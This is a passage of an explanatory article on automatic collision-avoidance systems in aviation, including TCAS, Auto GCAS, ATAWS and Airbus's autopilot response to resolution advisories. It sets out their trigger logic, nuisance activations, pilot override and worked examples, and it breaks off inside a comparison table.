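# Automatic avoidance maneuvers that do not wait for the pilot

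## From warning to automatic maneuver

An automatic avoidance maneuver is one that a machine starts and flies to prevent a collision, without waiting for the human to act. Some fighter aircraft pull themselves out of a dive toward the ground. Some airliners climb or descend on autopilot to miss other traffic, and some light aircraft can land by themselves when the pilot no longer can. Cars have a similar system, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. All of these systems followed older devices that only warn, and engineers went further because warnings have limits.

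### Warnings of ground and traffic

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is an accident in which a crew unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground or water. The industry first responded with the ground proximity warning system. SKYbrary's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Response to EGPWS* recounts that this system's functions were limited and that an enhanced version followed. The enhanced version, which pilots know as EGPWS or TAWS, combines a worldwide database of terrain, obstacles and runways with accurate navigation.

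When the danger is close, a voice in the cockpit calls "Terrain, terrain" and then "Pull up". The pilot must then fly the escape manually. Ishihara (2019), of the manufacturer Honeywell, lists the steps: apply full thrust, disconnect the autopilot, raise the nose firmly until the aircraft is close to a stall, and keep climbing until the warning stops and the flight is safe. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that the equipment only alerts the pilot, and that avoiding the ground depends on what the pilot does next.

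The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), known internationally as ACAS, is designed to prevent collisions with other aircraft. A 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon prompted the search for such a system, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress required it on larger passenger aircraft after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft's transponders, which also answer air traffic control radar, and determines each aircraft's range and altitude from the replies. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

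TCAS produces two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets an upward instruction and the other a downward one.

The autopilot moves the controls to hold the path that the crew has selected. The flight director only displays guidance bars that show the pilot which control inputs to make. Pilots normally respond to an RA by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand, except on aircraft with AP/FD TCAS, an Airbus mode in which the autopilot flies the RA or the flight director guides the pilot through it.

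### One alert, second by second

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) treats an alert as a chain that runs from a sensor through processing to a light, sound or vibration in the cockpit. To avoid a collision, a pilot must then notice the alert, believe it, decide what to do and move the controls, and the aircraft needs time to change its path.

Take two airliners flying level toward each other at the same altitude, somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, with a closing speed of 500 knots. TCAS measures danger mainly in time. It divides the distance between the aircraft by the speed at which that distance shrinks:

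time to closest approach (seconds) = 3600 × range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

In this altitude band the FAA gives a threshold of 40 seconds for the traffic advisory and 25 seconds for the RA. Our two airliners reach the first at about 5.6 nautical miles and the second at about 3.5. (For slow closures, where the simple formula would let an intruder creep very near without an alert, fixed distances take over.)

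The pilot now has 25 seconds. The TCAS software assumes that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds, accelerating gently at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. That rate is 25 feet per second, and reaching it takes about three seconds. If only one of the two aircraft maneuvers, and its pilot does exactly what the software assumes, a simple calculation gives a vertical separation of about 460 feet when they pass. TCAS's target at this altitude is 350 feet. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond instead of five, the separation falls to roughly 335 feet, just short of the target.

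Pilots have less time to respond to some alerts. If the first RA proves insufficient, for instance because the other aircraft changes its path, TCAS strengthens or reverses the instruction. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, gives pilots two and a half seconds to begin responding to the new instruction.

Honeywell has recorded data on how real crews respond to terrain warnings. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the most common response time in this data was two seconds, measured from the alert until the nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees. Ishihara had expected pilots to react much sooner to "Pull up" than to milder alerts, but they did not. Two seconds is quick, but some responses were slower, and those are more likely to end in accidents. The measured time also covers only the start of an escape maneuver.

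### Where the pilot drops out

The arithmetic above presupposes a pilot who hears the alert and accepts it. Either can fail.

A busy pilot may not take in an alert. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the pace of combat can cause task saturation, when a fighter pilot has too many tasks to attend to, and target fixation, when one object absorbs all of the pilot's attention. A disoriented pilot, who no longer knows which way is up, may hear "Pull up" clearly and still not know which way to move the stick.

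The FAA warns that frequent false or unneeded alerts lower a crew's confidence in the system, and that the crew may then ignore a real one. Many of the terrain alerts in Honeywell's records may have come in clear daylight, when airline procedures did not require a response. The US business aviation association calls pilot response to terrain warnings a key risk factor in CFIT, according to AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents*.

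In a traffic conflict, the pilot may also have competing advice. According to EUROCONTROL, pilots ignore a resolution advisory (RA) or fly the opposite way mainly because they misread the display or mishear the call, give priority to an air traffic control instruction, or see an aircraft and avoid it by their own judgment. The controller does not normally know about the RA until the crew reports it, and the aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the RA. Disregarding an RA can also leave the other aircraft less protected, because its collision avoidance unit has already selected the complementary direction.

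Finally, the pilot may be unable to respond. In a tight turn or pull-up, the forces on the body can drain blood from the head until the pilot faints, a condition called G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016 over Arizona. An F-16 student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up". The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. More warnings would not have helped, because the student was unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent, ended the dive.

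Taking people out of the chain also changes when the machine has to act. A car approaching a wall is a simple example. At speed *v* and with braking deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. A driver who takes *t* seconds to react needs *vt* more. At 20 meters per second, with braking of 8 meters per second squared, the car needs 25 meters to stop, and a reaction time of a second and a half adds another 30. So a warning has to sound at 55 meters, when the driver may well be about to brake anyway, while an automatic brake can wait until 25 meters.

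Inside that last distance, the car has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues build their theory on this distinction between states that are free of collision and states from which the vehicle can still remain so. Acting late has an advantage, since fewer harmless situations look dangerous at 25 meters than at 55, but it leaves nobody time to check the automatic maneuver.

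### Needless action, faulty action and the pilot's way out

A system can intervene unnecessarily in two ways. A nuisance activation comes from a system working as designed in a situation that did not require it, while an erroneous activation comes from a fault or wrong data. The US rule on cockpit alerts, as the FAA (2022) sets it out, makes much the same distinction. It requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts and, separately, to give the crew a way to silence an alert caused by a failure of the alerting function.

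In a typical nuisance RA, an aircraft is climbing fast toward an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. The crew is about to level off, but TCAS has data only on the closing speeds, so it issues an RA. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) calls "nuisance alert" a misnomer because the equipment is working as designed and the crew should comply. By contrast, an RA would be erroneous if it resulted from the other aircraft's transponder reporting a false altitude.

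Whether an alert or maneuver counts as needless depends on the standard used, so nuisance rates measured by different standards are hard to compare. For flights above roughly 10,000 feet, EUROCONTROL counts an RA as a nuisance unless the two aircraft, left alone, would at some moment have been within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically of each other. This can be determined only afterward, from recorded data. For Auto GCAS, Hobbs and colleagues report a standard under which a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins after an aware pilot would already have maneuvered.

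The distinction between nuisance and error matters more once the machine can move the controls, because a false alarm can then move the aircraft instead of only distracting the pilot. If a navigation sensor failed, a ground avoidance system without safeguards could roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground.

Pilots can refuse an automatic maneuver in two ways, which the design requirements for Auto GCAS list separately. They can override it, which means stopping or overpowering a maneuver already under way, or they can disable the system in advance so that it cannot act. After an override, the system can still protect the pilot in the next emergency, but a disabled system cannot, even if the pilot has fainted and would not have refused the maneuver.

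### How much the machine does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. In these terms, ordinary TCAS is already highly automated, because it senses nearby traffic, predicts conflicts and chooses the maneuver, leaving the pilot only to fly it. The dispute over automatic maneuvers is largely about whether to automate that last step as well.

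The systems discussed here can be sorted into four degrees of automation. At the first, the system warns the crew, as when "Traffic, traffic" alerts them to another aircraft without prescribing a maneuver. At the second, it advises, as when an RA gives a vertical speed to fly. At the third, it acts unless the crew vetoes it. AP/FD TCAS works this way when the autopilot is engaged, with the autopilot flying the RA while the crew watches and may disconnect it. At the fourth, the system takes control, completes a recovery and hands the aircraft back, as Auto GCAS does once the path ahead is clear. The third and fourth overlap in practice, because a conscious pilot can also override Auto GCAS.

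Many such systems use a general design called run time assurance. A monitor watches the main controller, which may be a person or a computer, and replaces its commands when they become unsafe. Some versions change the commands only as much as safety requires. These resemble envelope protection, which stops or discourages the pilot from exceeding limits on speed, bank, pitch or load.

### Five views and what divides them

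Engineers, regulators and pilots have drawn different conclusions from all this, and five views recur.

- The machine should act only at the last moment, after any alert pilot would have reacted. Until then it should stay out of the way.
- The autopilot should fly the avoidance maneuver as routine. The crew then supervises a familiar piece of equipment and does not have to switch to hand flying under stress.
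- The machine should take over only when nobody on board can fly. The trigger is the pilot's incapacity, and the task may extend all the way to a landing.
- Computers should limit the pilot's inputs and leave the pilot flying. They hold the aircraft inside its safe limits without choosing a path for it.
- The pilot should keep the final say. The FAA takes this position on TCAS, which in its words "does not alter nor diminish" the crew's responsibility or authority, and it advises pilots to disengage an autopilot that is not complying with the RA.

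Some of these views are compatible. A last-moment system can have an override, and an airliner can have both envelope protection and an autopilot that flies RAs. The views conflict when a designer has to decide how early the machine may act, or which command prevails when the pilot's and the machine's differ.

The obvious test of each approach is how many lives it saves. For recoveries from a dive, the usual unit is the save, an event in which an automatic recovery is officially credited with preventing a crash. For traffic avoidance, analysts prefer the risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the system removes three quarters of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk.

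Automatic systems save lives, but they also sometimes intervene needlessly. In cars this is called phantom braking, when the car brakes with no real obstacle or danger ahead. Most needless interventions are merely unwelcome, but some automatic actions have created new dangers, and that harm needs separate treatment. Pilots and drivers also have to accept the system, because it can't protect anyone if they switch it off.

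## Recovery at the last moment: ground avoidance in fighter aircraft

Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin designed Auto GCAS to take the controls only after a competent pilot would have pulled up. They did this because warnings had not worked. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force had put six different ground warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. CFIT still accounted for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*.

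Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that the warnings often came so early that pilots learned to ignore them. The Air Force also looked at pilot experience and training, but neither total nor recent flying experience affected the accident rate, and extra training did not help. Swihart, Barfield and Griffin (2011), in *Design, integration and flight test of an autonomous ground collision avoidance system*, concluded that any further large reduction in the accident rate would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

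An automatic recovery can start later than a warning, because it needs no allowance for human reaction time. If it starts only after any competent pilot would have acted, an attentive pilot will never trigger it. A pilot who has not acted by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, and will crash without the automatic pull-up. By this argument, the system does not reduce the pilot's authority, because it never overrules a decision that a pilot in a fit state would have made.

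The argument holds only if the system can predict its own recovery accurately enough to wait that long, and if the engineers know when a competent pilot would act.

### From terrain map to pull-up

An early version flew on an F-16 research aircraft in the mid-1980s as a safety measure for other tests. It used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 engineers switched to a digital terrain map. The Air Force began fitting the finished system to its operational F-16s in 2014.

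The software repeats the same cycle throughout the flight. It first uses satellite positioning and inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's accelerations and rotations, to locate the aircraft on a terrain map that the pilot loaded before takeoff. Because the map is in memory, the software can examine ground several miles away in any direction.

It then selects the relevant part of the map, usually a fan-shaped area with its narrow end at the aircraft. When the aircraft turns, the fan bends in the same direction. In a steep dive, the area becomes an octagon because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, producing a single profile like a side view of the ground ahead. This is cautious because it treats a peak off to one side as if it were directly in the way.

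The software also calculates the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that instant. In the recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which means the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. The software checks whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground, not whether it is heading for the ground, because a fighter in a dive always is, and its pilot usually has a good reason to dive.

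Finally, it compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain profile, with a safety buffer added. The autopilot intervenes only when the path touches the profile, abruptly rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up.

The F-16 always flies this maneuver, whatever caused the emergency. Engineers can verify a fixed maneuver in advance, and the onboard computer can predict it quickly. Pilots also recognize it because they learned to recover the same way.

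The pilot gets some notice before the automatic maneuver. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass panel in front of the pilot that shows flight data. The chevrons move together as the trigger point approaches. Burns also reports an audible warning.

Kamlet (2016), in *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*, writes that the system then locks the pilot's controls. But in Burns's account, a conscious pilot can add to the automatic pull-up by pulling back on the stick, and can stop the maneuver at any time. The first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g, and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have without pulling.

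The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. This is called a latched design because the backup keeps control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. An unlatched system would return control as soon as the trigger condition disappeared, which might happen a moment into the pull-up, and it could then have to take over again.

The software that commands the maneuver has to run on the flight control computer, which has backup channels in case one fails, but the map and the predictions can run on ordinary electronics without such backups. Griffin's team therefore put monitors in the flight control system to check the other components and determine whether an automatic recovery would be safe.

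The F-16 system cannot move the throttle (The Aviationist, *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, 2016), so it must recover the aircraft with whatever engine power the pilot last set.

### Allowed states and recoverable states

Auto GCAS is a form of run time assurance in which the pilot is the main controller and the fixed pull-up is the backup. Hobbs and colleagues define safety in such a system with two sets of states. A state is everything relevant about the aircraft at one instant, such as its position, speed and attitude.

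The allowed set, C_A, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that instant. For ground avoidance, these are the states in which the aircraft is above the terrain. The safe set, C_S, is smaller:

C_S = all states from which the backup maneuver would keep the aircraft inside C_A at every later time

A car too close to a wall to stop, for example, is still in the allowed set but has left the safe set. Auto GCAS has to act while the aircraft is still in the safe set, preferably just before it leaves.

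Whether a state is safe depends on both the aircraft and the backup maneuver. An F-16 that can no longer escape with a 5 g pull-up might still escape with a harder pull, or by turning down a valley. Auto GCAS checks only its one maneuver, so its safe set leaves out some states from which a skilled pilot could recover. In those cases it acts earlier than necessary.

More maneuvers would give the system more options but complicate the software. The laboratory's companion system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine maneuvers, because a standard pull-up could cause a midair collision.

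Engineers can sometimes calculate the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. That is impractical with so many combinations of speed, attitude and terrain, so Auto GCAS tests the aircraft's current state by simulating the recovery during flight, but a simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

This design uses only the aircraft's state to determine when to act, so it does not have to detect a faint or distinguish disorientation from distraction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on newer safety filters for an F-16 research jet, compares many collision avoidance systems to a supervisor who lets the pilot fly without interruption until safety is at risk. But a system that uses only the aircraft's state cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is deliberately flying closer to the ground than the engineers expected.

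### A margin of one and a half seconds

To decide when to trigger the recovery, the engineers needed to know how close to the ground pilots are willing to go. They measured this as time available, which is how long the pilot could wait before the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe set. At that edge, the time available is zero, and a recovery started immediately would just scrape the ground.

They found the limit in flight tests in the 1990s. (Hobbs and colleagues give the year as 1995; Niedober, Ho and colleagues give it as 1997 in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2014).) Pilots flew toward the ground at many combinations of dive angle, bank angle, speed and g, and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the maneuver. The anxiety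 rating helped identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

The results showed that pilots accepted a recovery if it used much of the aircraft's maneuvering ability and began with no more than 1.5 seconds available to avoid the ground. An earlier recovery would feel like a nuisance.

Earlier efforts had used height above the ground as the trigger, which works badly for an aircraft with such a range of speeds and dive angles. In 1.5 seconds, an F-16 descends about 60 meters in a 10-degree dive at 450 knots and about 410 meters in a 55-degree dive at 652 knots. A single trigger height would start the recovery much too early in the first dive or much too late in the second. The F-22 program nevertheless chose a preset altitude as its trigger, although it kept the automatic recovery maneuvers.

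The 1.5 seconds also limit how much error the designers can tolerate. The terrain map, the position sensors and the predicted recovery path are all slightly wrong, and the software allows for this by acting earlier. If these allowances add up to more than 1.5 seconds, the system will act before pilots think it should. Burns says her team designed Auto GCAS to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. She says this is too late for an unaided pilot to recover but early enough for the computer.

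LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, note that a high-g pull-up lets a military aircraft get closer to the terrain before the system acts, which reduces needless activations. Certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g, but early tests in a small civil aircraft suggest that a choice of several escape paths can partly make up for the gentler pull.

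*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) gives the rule a strict mathematical definition. A recovery is nuisance-free if the aircraft's closest approach to the ground exactly equals the chosen buffer and at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until that point. The paper's design meets this standard without simulating the recovery path in flight, and it avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives.

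The original flight tests are good evidence of what alert pilots do when they dive at the ground on purpose and have little else to think about. They are weaker evidence about combat, where a pilot may accept a smaller margin to finish an attack. Strafing, in which the pilot dives at a ground target and fires the gun, brought many early complaints. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes a test pilot who says that the system will interrupt a pass that is slow and shallow, or very fast and steep, but that passes flown as planned cause no trouble. That is reassuring, but it also means that the system sometimes takes the controls from a pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is.

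Pilots can adjust the margin somewhat. The "norm" setting has safety buffers suited to most flying. The "min" setting reduces them as far as possible so pilots can fly very low without needless recoveries, but it gives less protection.

### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in a fixed order of priority, with preventing collisions last. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* gives the Air Force's wording in some detail.

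- Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- Do not interfere. The pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation, with the system in the background.
- Prevent collisions. The system must maneuver automatically to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

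When two requirements conflict, the system follows the one with higher priority. If trying to prevent a crash might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system becomes inactive. For example, it will not start a recovery during aerial refueling, when the tanker is close above and a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is landing, flying too slowly or close to a stall, or when a component it relies on has failed.

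LeClair and colleagues, who adapted the three requirements for small civil aircraft, distinguish between the first two. They treat a pull-up that comes too early as interference if the pilot does not need to correct it, and as potential harm if it could become dangerous unless the pilot steps in.

This order has a drawback, since an aircraft can still hit the ground while the system is inactive. Griffin and colleagues report that flight tests showed Auto GCAS could have prevented all of the F-16's past CFIT accidents in which the landing gear was up. A pilot can also fly into the ground with the gear down, on the approach to land. Lyons and colleagues say the design goal was to prevent up to 98 percent of past incidents.

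Avoiding harm is easy to defend as the first priority. The pilot needs no help on almost every flight, so even a rare dangerous intervention could kill more people than the system saves. Ranking non-interference above preventing collisions is harder to defend, because a needless pull-up is usually worth accepting to save a life. The designers answer that pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. If that is right, a system that intervened more readily would save fewer people.

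This claim about how pilots behave could be wrong, since pilots might tolerate more interruptions once they know someone the system has saved. But the designers had seen pilots ignore or switch off earlier warning systems because of such interruptions, and they had no record of saves to cite.

### The May 2016 recovery in numbers

The recovery of the unconscious F-16 student over Arizona is a good test of the design because the Air Force released his head-up display video. When the student fainted, the engine was in full afterburner, its highest power setting. The aircraft rolled to about 135 degrees of bank, well past vertical, and the nose dropped. Auto GCAS took over about 26 seconds after he lost control, when the aircraft was diving through 8,760 feet at 55 degrees and 652 knots.

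A simplified calculation shows how much height a recovery from this dive needs. Suppose that the wings are already level and that the speed stays constant. The pull-up turns the flight path upward at a rate of g(*n* − cos γ)/*V*, while the aircraft descends at *V* sin γ. Combining the two over the whole pull-up gives the height lost before the aircraft is level:

height lost = (*V*²/g) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

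Here *V* is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the initial dive angle, and *n* is the pull in multiples of g. At 652 knots, or 335 meters per second, *V*²/g is about 11,470 meters. With *n* = 5 and γ = 55 degrees, the logarithm is about 0.101, so the aircraft loses about 1,160 meters, or 3,800 feet.

| Strength of pull | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 2 g | about 4,070 m |
| 5 g | about 1,160 m |
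| 9 g | about 600 m |

At 2 g, the recovery would have had to begin above 13,000 feet even if the ground were at sea level. The aircraft would have been that high only a few seconds earlier. The height lost also grows with the square of the speed.

Any delay before the pull-up also loses height, because at this speed and angle the aircraft descends about 275 meters (900 feet) every second. A pilot who took two seconds to react to a warning would lose almost half as much height before starting the pull-up as during it.

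According to the formula, the F-16 should have leveled out at about 4,950 feet. Aviation Week put the actual low point at around 4,370 feet, in a passage that forum user megan (2016) reposted in *Auto-GCAS at work*. The aircraft therefore lost about 580 feet more than predicted, equivalent to about 0.6 seconds of extra diving.

The simplification leaves out several factors that could explain the difference. The aircraft first had to roll upright from a steeply banked position, and a 5 g pull takes time to build up. Its speed also varied, because the afterburner and gravity increased it while the drag of a hard pull reduced it. But the simplification also leaves out the student's help. He woke during the recovery and pulled back on the stick, briefly reaching 9.1 g. Without that, the aircraft would probably have gone lower.

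The aircraft still did not come very close to the ground. The radar altimeter showed a minimum of 2,940 feet, so the terrain there was probably about 1,430 feet above sea level. By that estimate, the aircraft was roughly 7,300 feet above the ground when the recovery began, and eight seconds from impact on a straight path. It could have started the same recovery about three seconds later without hitting the ground.

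The recovery seems early because the system times it by the predicted loss of height, which was much greater than the actual loss. According to Kamlet, the software calculated the recovery for an engine that stayed in full afterburner and a pilot who stayed unconscious. The system cannot rely on the pilot waking up, but in this case the student did wake and pulled the throttle back to idle.

If the student had woken at the same moment without Auto GCAS, he would have had roughly three seconds to understand where he was, roll the aircraft upright and start pulling, or slightly more if he pulled harder than 5 g. According to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, he later said that he was confused for "one second" before he saw the ground coming, so it is not certain that he would have died. Research cited by Altunkaya and Özkol puts the total incapacitation after such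 a faint at 28 seconds, and a pilot who took a few seconds longer than this student to recover would have had no chance.

### Warning first: the Navy's ATAWS

The US Navy and Marine Corps took a somewhat different approach for their older F/A-18 Hornets with the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS), which adds an automatic recovery to the existing warning system. Marine aviators had pushed for a system like Auto GCAS after several crashes between 2010 and 2016 and seeing it save F-16 pilots.

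*Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes how the software continuously predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and gives visual and audible warnings when a crash is nearly imminent. If the pilot does not respond, the system levels the wings, commands a rapid pull-up and returns control at a safe altitude. Like the F-16 system, it cannot move the throttles, which are manual on these aircraft.

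The two systems differ most clearly in the role of the warning. The F-16's chevrons mainly show the pilot that the system is about to act, while the Hornet's warning is meant to prompt the pilot to act, and the system takes over only if that fails. This gives the Hornet's pilot the first chance to recover, but it brings back the old problem that warnings must sound early, so pilots may still find them a nuisance even if the automatic pull-up never interrupts them.

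Two test squadrons flew the system on 64 flights between 2023 and 2025. They used the first 32 flights to test how it responded to different dives and recoveries. On another 16, over flat desert and mountains, they checked for false warnings and needless recoveries. On the last 16, the squadrons tested the complete system together over seven weeks. The flights covered 177 test points, which are planned combinations of conditions and maneuvers. Briggs reports that the system performed as well as the simulations had predicted or better, and that the few minor anomalies required no design changes.

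These encouraging results come from a fairly small program. Sixteen flights can expose a system that interferes often but can easily miss a fault that appears once in several hundred hours. By comparison, the Air Force Research Laboratory's F-16 tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro.

The Navy planned to start introducing ATAWS in 2026. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy is also preparing an automatic recovery system for the newer Super Hornet and Growler. Briggs writes that engineers may also be able to automate the throttles on those aircraft.

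## Letting the autopilot avoid other aircraft

Auto GCAS waits until any competent pilot would already have pulled up. On many Airbus airliners, by contrast, the autopilot starts to fly an RA as soon as TCAS issues it, while two conscious pilots watch. Airbus and SESAR, the European research program for air traffic management, argue that the task is difficult for pilots because an RA calls for a precise maneuver, comes rarely, and startles the crew. They say an autopilot can respond promptly and without overreacting.

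### Flying an advisory by hand

In a year of radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace, EUROCONTROL counted about one RA per 7,250 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, training programs recommend that crews practice the procedure at least once every three years.

In the traditional procedure, the pilot switches off both the autopilot and the flight director, whose bars would otherwise keep pointing along the old path. The pilot then raises or lowers the nose until the needle on the vertical speed scale moves from the red zone into the green one.

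Paule Botargues, the engineer who led development of the automatic mode at Airbus, wrote in the air traffic safety magazine HindSight (2008) that pilots rarely fly this way and that the switch interrupts whatever they were doing when the RA sounded. Airlines had reported late reactions, overreactions and some maneuvers in the wrong direction. Some of these responses had injured people in the cabin or carried the aircraft through its assigned altitude. Botargues attributed the errors to surprise and stress.

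Radar studies suggest that such errors are common. Airbus cites 2021 EUROCONTROL figures showing that crews responded correctly to 58.7 percent of RAs. In another 29.8 percent, they changed the aircraft's path but did not reach the required vertical speed. In the rest, they did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way. Crews correctly followed only about a third of the RAs that told them to climb or descend.

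Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL also concluded from radar recordings that pilots often do not fly RAs correctly. By one method, pilots were following 55 percent of RAs correctly after eight seconds and 54 percent after twelve. The second figure should have been higher if pilots were mainly responding too slowly. Radar measures these responses less accurately than onboard recorders do, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

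### AP/FD TCAS step by step

Suppose that an A350 is cruising on autopilot when another aircraft approaches.

The traffic advisory comes first and arms the automatic mode. "TCAS" then appears in blue on the display that shows which autopilot modes are in use. The pilot who is flying calls out "TCAS blue" and checks that the automatic throttle is engaged. If "TCAS" does not appear, the mode is unavailable and the pilot prepares to fly the RA by hand.

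If an RA follows, the mode engages without crew action. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft starts to climb or descend by itself, and the pilot checks that the needle reaches the green zone. If it is off, the pilot manually follows the flight director bars, which reappear automatically if they had been switched off. In both cases the aircraft normally keeps its lateral course, because TCAS commands only vertical maneuvers.

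The autopilot's next action depends on the type of RA. For a corrective RA, which requires a change of vertical speed, the autopilot aims for 200 feet per minute more than TCAS requires, so it responds to a 1,500-foot-per-minute climb RA by climbing at 1,700. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements for such systems, explains that the margin is there because, in Airbus trials, a needle right at the edge of the green zone could mislead pilots. If the RA is to level off, the target is exactly zero.

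A preventive RA only forbids a range of vertical speeds. If the aircraft is outside that range, the autopilot holds its current vertical speed. It will still level off at the crew's selected altitude because, as HindSight explains, a preventive RA never forbids level flight. Without this exception, the aircraft could avoid the traffic and then climb through its assigned altitude.

If the situation changes during the maneuver, TCAS can strengthen a climb RA from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it into a descent. It sends each change to the autopilot, which adopts the new target.

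When TCAS announces "Clear of conflict", the autopilot flies the aircraft back toward the selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot then chooses a suitable mode or vertical speed to comply with air traffic control. The crew must still report the RA to the controller if it took the aircraft off its clearance.

The mode has the same limits as TCAS, which issues no RAs below about 1,000 feet above the ground. If a terrain warning sounds, TCAS cancels any RA and issues no new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends.

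The crew can disconnect the autopilot and fly the RA by hand at any time. But SESAR says crews should not be able to disable the automatic response in advance while TCAS continues to issue RAs. A crew that does not want to follow RAs should put TCAS in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Otherwise its TCAS might coordinate with the other aircraft on a maneuver that the crew then does not fly.

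### How many airliners have it

All A350s and A380s have the mode, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. It is not available for the A340. In September 2021, the date of the latest published figures, 33 percent of A330s and 31 percent of A320-family aircraft had it in operation. These shares have probably risen, because new aircraft come with it. Airbus says that some of the older aircraft already had the necessary equipment and that their airlines only needed to activate the function.

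One obstacle is ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS on airliners, which uses different logic to decide when to issue an RA. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL reported that the automatic mode was not yet available on aircraft with ACAS Xa.

Crews who have the mode seem willing to use it. Airbus analyzed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of RAs. This percentage is probably based on a small number of RAs. Airline data suggest about one RA per 1,050 long-haul flights, which would give roughly 120 RAs, about eleven of them with the autopilot off. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, advises pilots with this equipment to keep the autopilot connected. The pilots' federation attaches conditions to its support.

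### What a poor response costs in feet

The earlier example of two airliners 25 seconds from their closest approach, only one of which maneuvers, can be extended to other responses. The vertical separation when they pass is

separation = *v* × (*T* − *d* − *v*/2*a*)

where *v* is the final rate of climb, *T* is the time to closest approach, *d* is the delay before the aircraft responds and *a* is its vertical acceleration. The last term accounts for the time the aircraft spends building up to its full rate of climb.

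For the response TCAS assumes, the last term is about 1.6 seconds. Subtracting that and the five-second delay leaves 18.4 seconds at 25 feet per second, or 460 feet.

The table compares this with other responses. The weak and excessive responses use the lowest and highest climb rates, and the corresponding accelerations, from a model of real pilots that SESAR used in its simulations.

| Response | Delay | Acceleration | Rate of climb (ft/min) | Separation |
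|---|---|---|---|---|
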